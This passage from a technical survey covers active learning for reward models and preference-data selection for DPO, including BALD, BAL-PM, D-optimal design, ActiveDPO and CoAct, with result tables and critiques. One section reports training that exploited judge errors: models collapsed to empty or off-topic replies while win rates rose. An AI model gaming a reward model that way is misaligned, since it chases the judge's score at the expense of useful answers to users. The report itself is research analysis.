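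The lead over random selection is more robust, because it appears on both kinds of benchmark in all five comparisons. It averages 3.8 points on the judged benchmarks, 2.3 on the automatic ones and 3.0 overall, so using only the automatic benchmarks would reduce it by about a quarter. ADG, the method based on divergent answers, was tested only on automatically scored benchmarks, so judge bias cannot explain any of its gain.

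The advantage of MIG's competitors over random selection depends more on judge-based benchmarks than MIG's does. On X-sota, the other four methods all score higher than random selection on the judged benchmarks and lower on the automatic ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the usual quality scores favour long conversations with several turns, which improve chat, while examples of mathematics and code usually have a single turn. IFD shows the same split on Tülu 3 with Llama, gaining 1.5 points on the judged benchmarks and losing 2.9 on the automatic ones. ZIP, which favours short examples, scores lower than random selection on both.

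About half of MIG's lead on the automatic benchmarks comes from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, on which MIG beats random selection by an average of 7.1 points. Without ARC, the average lead falls from 2.3 points to 1.3, and on X-sota it becomes a loss of 1.6.

Models probably don't learn that much more science from MIG's subsets. On MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, MIG and random selection score within 0.6 points of each other in four of the five comparisons. The MMLU prompts include five worked examples and the ARC prompts include none, so ARC may partly measure whether a model gives its answer in the expected form. With Mistral, ARC scores range from 54.92 to 76.27 depending on the selection method, while MMLU scores range only from 60.23 to 62.46.

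## How are comparisons chosen for labelling, and how many labels does it save?

The methods so far choose among finished examples, but in preference tuning the comparisons are chosen before they are labelled. *Active learning* methods estimate which comparisons the reward model would learn most from, send those for labelling, retrain the reward model and repeat. When the choice of comparisons is the main change, the reported savings over random selection range from nothing to about two thirds of the labels. Most of the evidence is about how well a reward model predicts the labels of comparisons it has not seen, and a better reward model does not necessarily produce a better chat model.

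### From rewards to probabilities

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives responses A and B the rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. Training minimises the average of −log P for the responses that annotators preferred, which is the cross-entropy of the labels.

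The simplest way to choose comparisons is *entropy sampling*, which takes the pairs where the predicted probability that people prefer one response over the other is closest to 50%. But a prediction of 50% can have two causes. The responses may be about equally good, so that annotators would split between them, or the model may not yet have learned to predict which one people prefer. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*, and more labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

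Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) separates the two by using several reward models that all fit the existing labels. For K models with predictions p₁ to p_K and average p̄,

BALD = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. Pairs 1 and 2 below are the earlier example of mutual information, now in nats, and pairs 3 and 4 are new:

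| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Entropy sampling ranks pair 1 above pair 3, but BALD reverses that order because the models' predictions differ on pair 3 and are all close to 50% on pair 1.

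A common shortcut is to rank pairs by the variance of the predictions. Expanding the entropy around p̄ shows how close this is to BALD:

BALD ≈ Var(p) / [2 p̄(1 − p̄)]

For pair 3, the variance is 0.0225 and the approximation gives 0.06, which matches the exact value to two decimals. For pair 2, where the models disagree more, it gives 0.32 instead of 0.37. The two rankings differ mainly for pairs whose average is close to 0 or 1, because BALD gives the same variance more weight there.

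These methods need models whose disagreement reflects what the labels leave uncertain. Researchers train an *ensemble*, which is several reward models with different random starting values or different samples of the labels. The version that needs the least compute trains several small output networks, or heads, on top of one frozen language model.

### An early test that found no benefit

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried this on real human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. For each member of the ensemble, they copied a language model with 417 million parameters, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a reward, and fine-tuned the whole network on a random half of the comparisons. At each step they drew 16 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 and labelled the one that looked most informative, up to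 a total of 4,096 labels.

None of the three selection rules tested did significantly better than random selection, on either Reddit posts or news articles. The first rule was entropy sampling, and the second took the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble. The third picked an ensemble member at random and took the pair to which that member gave the highest reward.

In a second experiment to find the cause, the researchers trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation between that error and the ensemble's disagreement was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. If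 so, pretraining makes it harder to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, even though it makes the model easier to train.

This experiment, like some of those that found no gain for instruction tuning, could easily have missed a useful one. Trained on the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with annotators on 61.84% of test comparisons, with a 95% interval of ±3.00 points over five seeds. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between seeds. If runs with 4,096 labels vary as much, two averages of five runs have to differ by about 3.5 points to be significant. The weak correlation is better evidence than the missing gain, because it does not depend on detecting a small difference in accuracy.

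### Redundant batches

BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling) is a 2024 method designed to address this failure. Its developers attribute the failure to poor uncertainty estimates, as Gleave and Irving do, but also to labelling comparisons in batches. Retraining a large model after every label is impractical, so many comparisons must be chosen at once, but BALD scores each one as if it were the only one chosen.

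The two models that disagree about pair 2 show what goes wrong. The first label is worth 0.37 nats. If the batch also contains an identical pair, BALD scores that at 0.37 as well, for a total of 0.74. But there are only two models to choose between, so no number of labels can provide more than log 2, or 0.69 nats. The correct figure comes from the joint distribution of the two labels. One model gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 to the four possible results, and the other gives the same numbers in reverse order. The mutual information is

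1.16 − 0.65 = 0.51 nats

so the second label adds only about 0.15. A method called BatchBALD uses this joint calculation, but the number of possible results doubles with every comparison in the batch. A batch of 100 has about 10³⁰ of them. Approximations exist, though they are still expensive.

BAL-PM avoids the calculation by adding a second term to the score:

score = BALD + β × entropy of the selected prompts

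Entropy here measures how spread out the selected prompts are in the language model's embedding space, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A prompt far from all the earlier ones usually adds the most entropy. This term needs no labels, so the method can account for each new prompt before any annotator has seen the batch. The method also still works when the ensemble's disagreement is a poor guide, because it then falls back on covering the prompts widely. The entropy term depends only on the prompts, so it does not capture whether two responses to the same prompt differ in an interesting way.

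BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. These are the most encouraging results for methods that build on BALD, because they come from human preference data. Part of the saving probably comes from coverage rather than from BALD, just as the instruction-tuning scores improved once researchers added clusters.

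### What does a third fewer labels mean?

A saving of 33% means that the method reaches a given level of performance with about two-thirds of the labels, and a saving of 68% means that it needs about a third. Learning curves for reward models flatten as labels accumulate, so a small lead in performance can correspond to a large saving in labels.

If accuracy under random selection rises by one point each time the number of labels doubles, a method that stays 0.6 points ahead needs a third fewer labels to reach the same accuracy, and one that stays 1.6 points ahead needs two thirds fewer. Gleave and Irving's experiment could not have detected either lead if its runs varied as much as estimated above. BAL-PM's savings therefore contradict their result less sharply than the percentages suggest.

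Log-likelihood, the average log of the probability that the reward model gives to the responses people preferred, can improve without any change in accuracy. If the model's probability for the preferred response rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the log-likelihood of that comparison goes from −0.51 to −0.11, but the model ranks the two responses correctly in both cases. Better probabilities help in deciding which comparison to label next, but they may not change which response a chat model learns to give.

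### Choosing comparisons by Fisher information

An older branch of statistics, the design of experiments, leads to a related rule that needs only one reward model. It treats the last layer of that model as a logistic regression. Each response has an embedding, the vector that enters the last layer, and the reward is a weighted sum of its entries. If d is the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, and p is the predicted probability that the first one wins, the *Fisher information* of a set of comparisons is the matrix

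M = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so it favours pairs whose outcome is uncertain. The matrix d dᵀ records the direction in which the responses differ. The inverse of M approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so more information in a direction means less uncertainty about the weights in that direction.

A *D-optimal* design selects the set with the largest determinant of M. The determinant measures volume, and a larger one means a smaller region of plausible weights. Take an embedding with two entries, and suppose that the labels so far have provided 4 units of information about the first weight and 1 about the second. The determinant is 4 × 1 = 4. There are three candidates for the next label:

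| Candidate | Difference d | p | New determinant | Information gain, nats | Entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.50 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0.95 | 4 × 1.19 = 4.76 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Candidate 2 scores highest because its outcome is uncertain and it concerns the weight whose value is less certain. Entropy sampling cannot distinguish it from candidate 1.

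The information gain in the table follows from treating the uncertainty about the weights as a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. One more comparison lowers it by

½ log [1 + p(1 − p) dᵀΣd]

When the gain is small, this is close to ½ p(1 − p) dᵀΣd, which is also the variance approximation to BALD for this model. For a single comparison, maximising the determinant is therefore nearly the same as maximising BALD, provided that all the uncertainty is in the last layer. The determinant handles batches more naturally, because a second comparison in the same direction adds less once the first is in M.

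Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested D-optimal selection in a version that looks only at the new batch and in one that also counts the earlier labels. Finding the best batch exactly would take far too long, so they use a shortcut. They give every candidate a weight of 1, calculate how fast the determinant would change with each weight, and take the candidates with the largest values. Apart from a factor common to all of them, the value for a comparison is

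p(1 − p) dᵀM⁻¹d

where M now includes the whole candidate pool. This favours unusual comparisons. If 100 identical comparisons are the only ones that point in some direction, each has a value of 1/100, while a comparison alone in its direction has a value of 1. But identical comparisons still have identical values, so the shortcut gives up some of the determinant's protection against redundant batches.

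### Gains over random and entropy selection

Shen and colleagues used prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The responses and embeddings came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each round they drew 500 prompts with 10 responses each, which gives 22,500 possible comparisons between responses to the same prompt. From 20,000 of these, each of eight methods selected between 125 and 1,000 for labelling. The reward model was a small network on top of the embeddings, and they ran every experiment with five seeds.

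The researchers measured the rank correlation between the trained reward model's rewards and the correct ones, over 500 responses to each test prompt. They also used *best-of-N*, which means taking the response the reward model scored highest and checking how good it really was.

Both D-optimal versions did better than random selection, entropy sampling and BatchBALD, and their results varied less between runs. Both versions did best with small batches and frequent retraining. Shen and colleagues present these results as learning curves and do not give the share of labels saved.

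Entropy sampling improved most when the researchers allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, which gave it many more pairs to choose from, about 25 million for 500 prompts by their count. But people may not be able to supply such labels. An annotator can say which of two answers about gas prices is better, but may have no sensible way to compare a good answer about gas prices with a good playlist.

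The labels in this experiment came from "golden" reward models that other researchers had already trained, not from people. These models also served as the truth in both tests. A reward model scores every pair by the same standard, whereas human annotators differ from each other and from one day to the next. Its labels on close pairs, which D-optimal selection favours, are therefore probably more useful than human labels would be.

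*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) develops a design that adapts to how difficult a particular reward model is to learn, and a simpler greedy rule based on uncertainty. It reports better reward-model accuracy and best-of-N results than existing methods.

### When annotators differ

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the determinant to the choice of annotator as well as the choice of comparison. In their model, each annotator has a "rationality" β for each topic, which multiplies the reward difference. An annotator with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. The information from one label is then proportional to

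β² p(1 − p), where p = σ(β × reward difference)

The most rational annotator does not always provide the most information. When two responses differ in reward by 2, annotators with a rationality β of 0.5, 1 and 2 provide 0.049, 0.105 and 0.071 units of Fisher information about that difference. The annotator with β = 2 is so likely to choose the better response that the choice reveals little about how much better it is.

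The researchers tested this with Gemma 7B embeddings on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated model responses. They grouped the annotators into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics, and selected 5,000 comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models, averaged over nine subsets of RewardBench, three from AlpacaEval and six on programming. "Unweighted" means the method leaves the factor p(1 − p) out of the determinant.

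| Comparisons chosen by | Annotators chosen by | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant | Determinant | 68.3 | 68.1 |
| Determinant | Random | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| Unweighted determinant | Random | 63.3 | 65.1 |
| Random | Determinant | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| Random | Random | 62.7 | 64.4 |

Choosing both comparisons and annotators scores 5.6 and 3.7 points higher than random selection. Choosing only the comparisons scores 1.1 points higher than random with batches of 50, but 2.8 points lower with batches of 100, where it does worse on all nine subsets. The gain therefore depends on choosing annotators as well.

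Batch size doesn't affect random selection, so the two random scores in the last row should be the same. They differ by 1.7 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. By that standard, the lead from choosing both is real, but most of the other differences from random selection are doubtful.

Larger batches may hurt because Liu and colleagues fill each batch with the comparisons that score highest individually, which allows the redundancy BAL-PM tries to prevent. They also point out that leaving p(1 − p) out of the determinant makes the design suboptimal, yet with batches of 100 this unweighted version scores 3.5 points higher than the full one, which is another reason to doubt the theory. The weights depend on the current reward model's predictions, which may be too poor early on to help.

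In the simulations, the theory works as expected. With 1,000 labels chosen one at a time, the estimated reward weights were on average 3.30 units from the true ones under random selection, 1.48 when the method chose only comparisons, and 1.25 when it chose both. Choosing comparisons alone gave almost 90% of the improvement over random selection. But the simulated rewards had only 5 weights and exactly the form that the method assumes. The reward model for PRISM has 3,072 weights, and human preferences may not be a weighted sum of the features in Gemma's embeddings.

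A best-of-N test on PRISM gives smaller differences. Each question has two to four responses with human ratings, and the researchers averaged the ratings of the responses that each reward model picked. With batches of 50, the average was 69.7 for the full method, 68.7 for random selection and 68.4 for choosing comparisons only. With batches of 100, random selection rose to 69.3 while the other two hardly changed. Liu and colleagues find the full method's lead statistically significant at both batch sizes, but with batches of 100 it is only 0.5 points, about as much as the random score changed between the two experiments.

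The method also needs estimates of how rational each annotator is before it can choose between them. There are about 300 of these values, one for nearly every combination of annotator group and topic, and they are estimated from existing preference data. A developer without such data would have to collect some first, and a fair count of the labels saved would subtract those labels.

### How good are the uncertainty estimates now?

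BALD and the determinant can choose good comparisons only if the reward model's uncertainty estimates are roughly right. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of producing these estimates, including ensembles of small heads and a Bayesian last layer similar to the one used in D-optimal selection. The experiments used three preference datasets and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The main score rewards confident, correct predictions and penalises confident, wrong ones.

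The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice between methods. Both methods leave the language model frozen, and both did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model than when it was general-purpose. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which usually started from general-purpose models, could have used a better starting model.

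This helps explain why the results on active learning vary so much, and it suggests an easy improvement. But the reward models that provided the better starting point were trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Anyone who can use such a model may have less need to save a few thousand labels, unless the new labels concern preferences the model has not learned. The study also did not test whether better uncertainty estimates reduce the number of labels needed.

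Evidence from outside language models suggests that real annotators may make the problem harder. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests reward learning on simulated control tasks, such as moving a robotic hand or finding a way through a maze. In the main experiments, the labels always favoured the behaviour with the higher true reward. With comparisons chosen by disagreement, the paper's method matched or beat other algorithms in most of the 12 tasks, but did very badly in two. With labels from crowd workers instead, no algorithm did better with active selection than with random selection. None of them learned to predict those labels well, so this result may reflect the labels more than the selection method. The researchers designed their method for a single annotator and left the case of several to later work.

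### A tenfold saving from several changes at once

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report by far the largest saving. They tuned Google's Gemma models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference tuning that uses a reward model. Their algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues use information-directed exploration, which chooses comparisons using a network that represents uncertainty about the reward. But they also update the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, whereas the ordinary version trains on a fixed set of labels, and they add a small positive amount to every reinforcement signal. The tenfold saving reflects all these changes together, so we can't tell from it how many labels the choice of comparisons saves. They also expect a thousandfold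 saving with a million labels, but this means extrapolating to 50 times as many labels as they used to match the ordinary version. Experiments like those of Oh and colleagues test the choice of comparisons more cleanly, because they keep the rest of the training fixed and evaluate the tuned model.

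## Does choosing comparisons this way produce a better model?

Choosing comparisons this way does not reliably produce a better model. In several small experiments, models tuned on actively chosen comparisons did better than models tuned on random ones, but in the broadest test so far they mostly did worse. The papers also differ on whether to choose pairs that are hard for the model to separate or pairs where it strongly favours one response.

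### The original claim

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combined two scores, both computed from the model being tuned. The first is the entropy of the model's responses to a prompt, which they estimate from eight sampled responses:

H(x) ≈ −(1/8) Σ log p(yₙ | x)

The log-probabilities are summed over tokens, so this score has the same bias towards length as the summed cross-entropy score.

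The second score uses the reward that is implicit in DPO:

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

Here p is the current model, p₀ is the model before preference tuning, and β is a constant. The reward is positive if tuning has made the response more likely. The *margin* of a pair is the absolute difference between the rewards of its two responses. Muldrew and colleagues choose the pairs with the largest margins. Their combined method keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, generates two responses to each, and sends the pairs with the largest margins for labelling.

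A large margin means that the model is confident about which response is better, so the label has low entropy. This makes the margin rule the opposite of entropy sampling. It is meant to find pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, because DPO gives those more weight. The weight is σ(r_loser − r_winner). With a margin of 2, it is 0.88 if the model ranked the pair wrongly and 0.12 if it ranked it correctly. A tie has a weight of 0.5, so pairs with a margin of 2 have a higher average weight than ties only if the model ranked more than half of those pairs wrongly. That may happen early in training, but it should become rarer as the model learns the labeller's preferences.

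Later papers often get the rule backwards. For example, the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among methods that target low-confidence cases.

Muldrew and colleagues tested the method on two models with about 0.8 billion parameters. One completed film reviews in a positive tone and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. The opponent was the untuned model for reviews and a human-written summary for Reddit posts. The win rates, in percent, are averages over nine seeds:

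| Task and labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews, 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries, 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Entropy alone beats random selection by an average of 0.6 points, the margin alone by 2.6, and the two together by 3.0, so most of the gain comes from the margin. At the largest budgets, the combined method leads by about six standard errors on reviews and two on summaries, so at least the lead on reviews is hard to attribute to chance.

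The rows with 128 labels show roughly how large the noise is. In the first round the current model is still the untuned model, so every implicit reward is zero and the margin rule cannot rank the comparisons. Its 1-point leads in those rows must be due to chance.

### A broader test

Oh and colleagues tested the combined rule, with the margin in its original direction, on Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first tuned each model on the preferred responses, then ran 625 steps of online DPO with LoRA. The data came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of an Anthropic dataset and from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. They used 10,000 examples for each task and ran every combination with three seeds.

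The judges were DeBERTa (a small, weak reward model), Beaver (a reward model for safety), Skywork (a strong open reward model) and three sizes of GPT-5. In each experiment, the same judge labelled the pairs and measured the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO. To check the judges, Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

The table averages their results over Qwen3, Gemma and Llama, except in the last row, which averages the three GPT-5 judges for Qwen2.5 7B:

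| Task | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | 83.5 | 96.9 | −9.7 | −1.1 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | 67.1 | 74.6 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | 70.5 | 69.0 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 79.7 | 70.0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | 92.7 | 86.9 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
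| Helpfulness | Skywork | 75.0 | 68.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | 77.4 | 56.4 | +1.1 | −2.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | 47.2 | 57.0 | −9.8 | −6.5 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 family | 55.4 | 49.9 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection improves win rate negligibly, but random selection has the higher win rate in 17 of their 27 individual comparisons. These include all six judged by GPT-5, where random selection leads by an average of 7.6 points. On UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter models trained on actively selected pairs win only about half of their comparisons with the model they started from, so by that measure DPO on those pairs produced no improvement.

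With GPT-5 mini as the judge on harmlessness, selection gives lower win rates but slightly better benchmark accuracy for all three models. Selection may have changed the models less, which could explain both results. If the models already ranked most of the large-margin pairs correctly, DPO would have given those pairs small weights. The training settings imply about 10,000 labels per run, compared with at most 768 in the original experiments, so the models had much more time to learn to rank such pairs correctly.

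Oh and colleagues instead suggest that random choice works well because a well-pretrained model needs little steering and its own responses already provide varied and relevant pairs. This could explain why selection tied with random choice, but not why it did worse with the GPT-5 judges.

They tested only one selection rule, on two datasets, and no model above 7 billion parameters. They say selection might improve much larger models even less, or that those models might behave differently in ways that are hard to predict.

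### When the win rate rises and the model gets worse

A high win rate in these experiments does not always mean a better model. With DeBERTa as the judge on harmlessness, win rates often exceeded 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. When asked what naphthalene does, one Llama model trained this way replied that an election had not been rigged.

In an experiment with Gemma 2B that used Beaver as the judge, 16 sampled responses averaged 206 characters before training. After 200 steps, the average was 59 characters and 10 of the responses were empty. After 500 steps, all 16 were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to more than 70%, apparently because Beaver scored an empty response above many real ones. Judge biases towards length and formatting distort comparisons between finished models, but here the training itself exploited the judge's errors.

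Collapses like these explain the best results of active selection. For Gemma 2B on harmlessness with Beaver, accuracy changed by an average of −9.55 points with random selection (standard deviation 15.90) and +0.06 with active selection (standard deviation 0.36). With three runs, the random-selection figures are consistent with two runs that barely changed and one that lost about 28 points. The pattern was similar with DeBERTa, where the average change was −12.35 points with random selection and −0.39 with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable in fragile settings, but they doubt that this justifies making each update cycle about 20 times slower.

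Their full results give only weak support for this benefit. Random selection also collapsed with Llama 3.2 3B on harmlessness, so the problem is not specific to Gemma. On UltraFeedback, active selection collapsed with all three of the smaller models. If we count a standard deviation above 10 points as a sign of collapse, random selection has six cases in the 27 comparisons and active selection has three. Each case is consistent with a single failed run, which would mean 6 failures in 81 runs for random selection and 3 in 81 for active selection, a difference that chance could easily produce.

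Active selection also has the higher average win rate in three rows of the table because a random run collapsed in each. In the 20 comparisons without a collapse in either run, random selection has the higher win rate in 16, and active selection never leads by more than 2 points.

### ActiveDPO and a different score

*ActiveDPO* reports better results with a score based on gradients. For each pair of responses, the method computes

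g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)

which is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to raise the reward of the first response relative to the second. It then takes the pair with the largest gᵀV⁻¹g, where V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. This resembles the determinant rule for reward models, but it uses the language model's own weights instead of a last layer and leaves out the factor p(1 − p). To keep the calculation manageable, the method computes gradients only for the LoRA weights and compresses each one to 8,192 numbers.

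The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, every selection method chose 50 pairs from 3,000. A reward model trained on human judgments supplied the labels and scored the tuned models' responses to 100 prompts. The gradient method generally led to higher rewards than random selection, although the methods were almost level at the end of one learning curve. The researchers note that differences between methods tend to be smaller for larger models.

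They also tested Muldrew and colleagues' method, which did well with Gemma but fell below random selection with Llama 2. It started well and deteriorated in later rounds. The researchers attribute the decline to large margins eventually picking out pairs that the model already ranks correctly, the same problem the DPO weights suggest. This would also help explain why the method produced gains in the original paper but losses in Oh and colleagues' longer runs. It cannot explain the good start, though, because all the margins are zero in the first round.

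One argument for the gradient score is that different models may need different comparisons. To test this, the researchers tuned Gemma 2B on two instruction datasets, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The preference dataset that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Unlike a score from a separate reward model, a score computed from the model being tuned can take such differences into account.

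### CoAct and the labels it does not buy

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, tested selection on reasoning problems, where a program can check the final answer. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, on competition mathematics (MATH) and on physics problems (WebInstruct). GPT-5, which could see the reference answers, labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds. The table gives the accuracy after the last round:

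| Model and dataset | Random | Entropy | Margin, reversed | Both | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 34.57 | 36.56 | 37.28 | 39.41 | 43.58 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 12.07 | 12.94 | 11.08 | 13.07 | 14.46 |
| Llama 3, WebInstruct | 9.62 | 10.11 | 14.53 | 14.87 | 15.97 |
| Qwen3, GSM8K | 93.57 | 94.02 | 94.03 | 94.58 | 94.84 |
| Qwen3, MATH | 70.89 | 70.14 | 70.52 | 70.21 | 75.71 |
| Qwen3, WebInstruct | 44.12 | 47.83 | 51.25 | 52.48 | 53.96 |

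Selecting by entropy beats random selection in five of the six comparisons, and by an average of 1.1 points over all six. Selecting by margin beats it by an average of 2.3 points, and combining the two by 3.3. Muldrew and colleagues choose the pairs with the largest margins. Xu and colleagues credit the rule to them but choose the pairs with the smallest margins, and also report gains. Either the better direction depends on the task, or some of the gains are noise.

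The differences on WebInstruct could well be noise, because it has only 156 test questions. With random selection, Llama's accuracy there was 7.69% before training, 5.13% after three rounds and 9.62% after four. Without WebInstruct, the average leads shrink to 0.6 points for entropy, 0.5 for the reversed margin and 1.5 for both together. The scores average three sets of generated answers, but they seem to come from one training run per method.

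CoAct's own lead over random selection is larger, at 5.6 points on average, but most of it does not come from choosing which pairs to label. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. One with the most common final answer becomes the preferred response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response.
2. GPT-5 checks 150 pairs on which the solutions agree least. It also checks 150 on which they agree well but whose problems look unlike those that GPT-5 has already confirmed.
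3. The model trains on the checked pairs and on the remaining pairs with high agreement, which nobody has checked.
4. The model also writes new problems similar to ones it got right, and labels its solutions by the same rule.

CoAct therefore trains on 865 to 1,792 pairs per round, although GPT-5 labels only 300 of them. When Xu and colleagues removed the unchecked pairs and the new problems, Llama scored 36.38 on GSM8K, 11.95 on MATH and 13.53 on WebInstruct. These scores average 1.9 points above random selection, compared with 5.9 for the full method, so about two thirds of the full method's gain comes from the extra training data that the model labels itself. They are also lower than the scores from combining entropy and reversed margin on all three datasets.

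### What differs between the experiments?

All four studies generate pairs from the model being trained, so the difference between online and offline data can't explain their disagreement. They differ in several other ways:

| Study | Labels | Labeller | Test | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | 128–768 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 9 |
| Oh and colleagues | About 10,000 | One of six judges | The same judge, plus seven benchmarks | 3 |
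| *ActiveDPO* | 50 per round | Reward model | The same reward model | Not stated |
| Xu and colleagues | 1,200 | GPT-5 with reference answers | Exact answers | Apparently 1 |

The positive results come from experiments with far fewer labels than the negative one, which fits the idea that these methods help most while the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and judges, and no study has tested the same selection rule at sizes from a few hundred labels to 10,000 with everything else fixed.

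In three of the studies, the same labeller labels the training comparisons and evaluates the trained model, so a gain may mean only that the model learned that labeller's preferences faster. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by checking answers exactly, but their study does the least to rule out a lucky training run.

### Close calls or clear differences?

The disagreement about margins partly reflects two different aims. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* is about reward models and argues for choosing close comparisons. Suppose the estimated difference in reward is between 1 and 5 for one pair of responses, and between −0.2 and 0.4 for another. The first estimate is much less precise, but it already shows which response is better. The order of the second pair is still unknown, so its label is more useful to a reward model, which has to rank responses.

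Two responses of nearly equal quality may teach a chat model little about what to write. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 open models and used an ensemble of small networks to estimate each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each selection method then picked two responses for a large language model to compare.

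The InfoMax method chooses the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, while DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality. Suppose responses A, B and C have estimated rewards of 2 ± 0.2, 0 ± 1.5 and −2 ± 0.2. The probability that A beats B could be from 0.57 to 0.98, while the probability that A beats C is between 0.97 and 0.99. InfoMax would choose a pair that includes B, and DeltaUCB would choose A and C, even though A is almost certain to win.

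DeltaUCB and a related method that uses random sampling consistently did better than random selection and InfoMax, both for reward models and for models tuned with DPO. Melikidze and colleagues report matching or beating earlier ways of building preference datasets with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. These results are good evidence that active selection can help, but not that the most informative label makes the best training example.

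The result is compatible with Oh and colleagues' experiments, where large margins failed. Responses from 30 models vary widely in quality, so a large predicted difference is probably real. When both responses come from one model, their quality usually differs less. The DPO margin is also only an indirect sign of quality, because it measures how tuning has changed the responses' probabilities.

### Selecting pairs that already have labels

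A developer who already has a labelled preference dataset can use the labels to choose which pairs to train on. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* subtracts the implicit reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one and keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The rewards come from an existing DPO-tuned model and the model it was tuned from, so the method does not need to run the model that will be trained.

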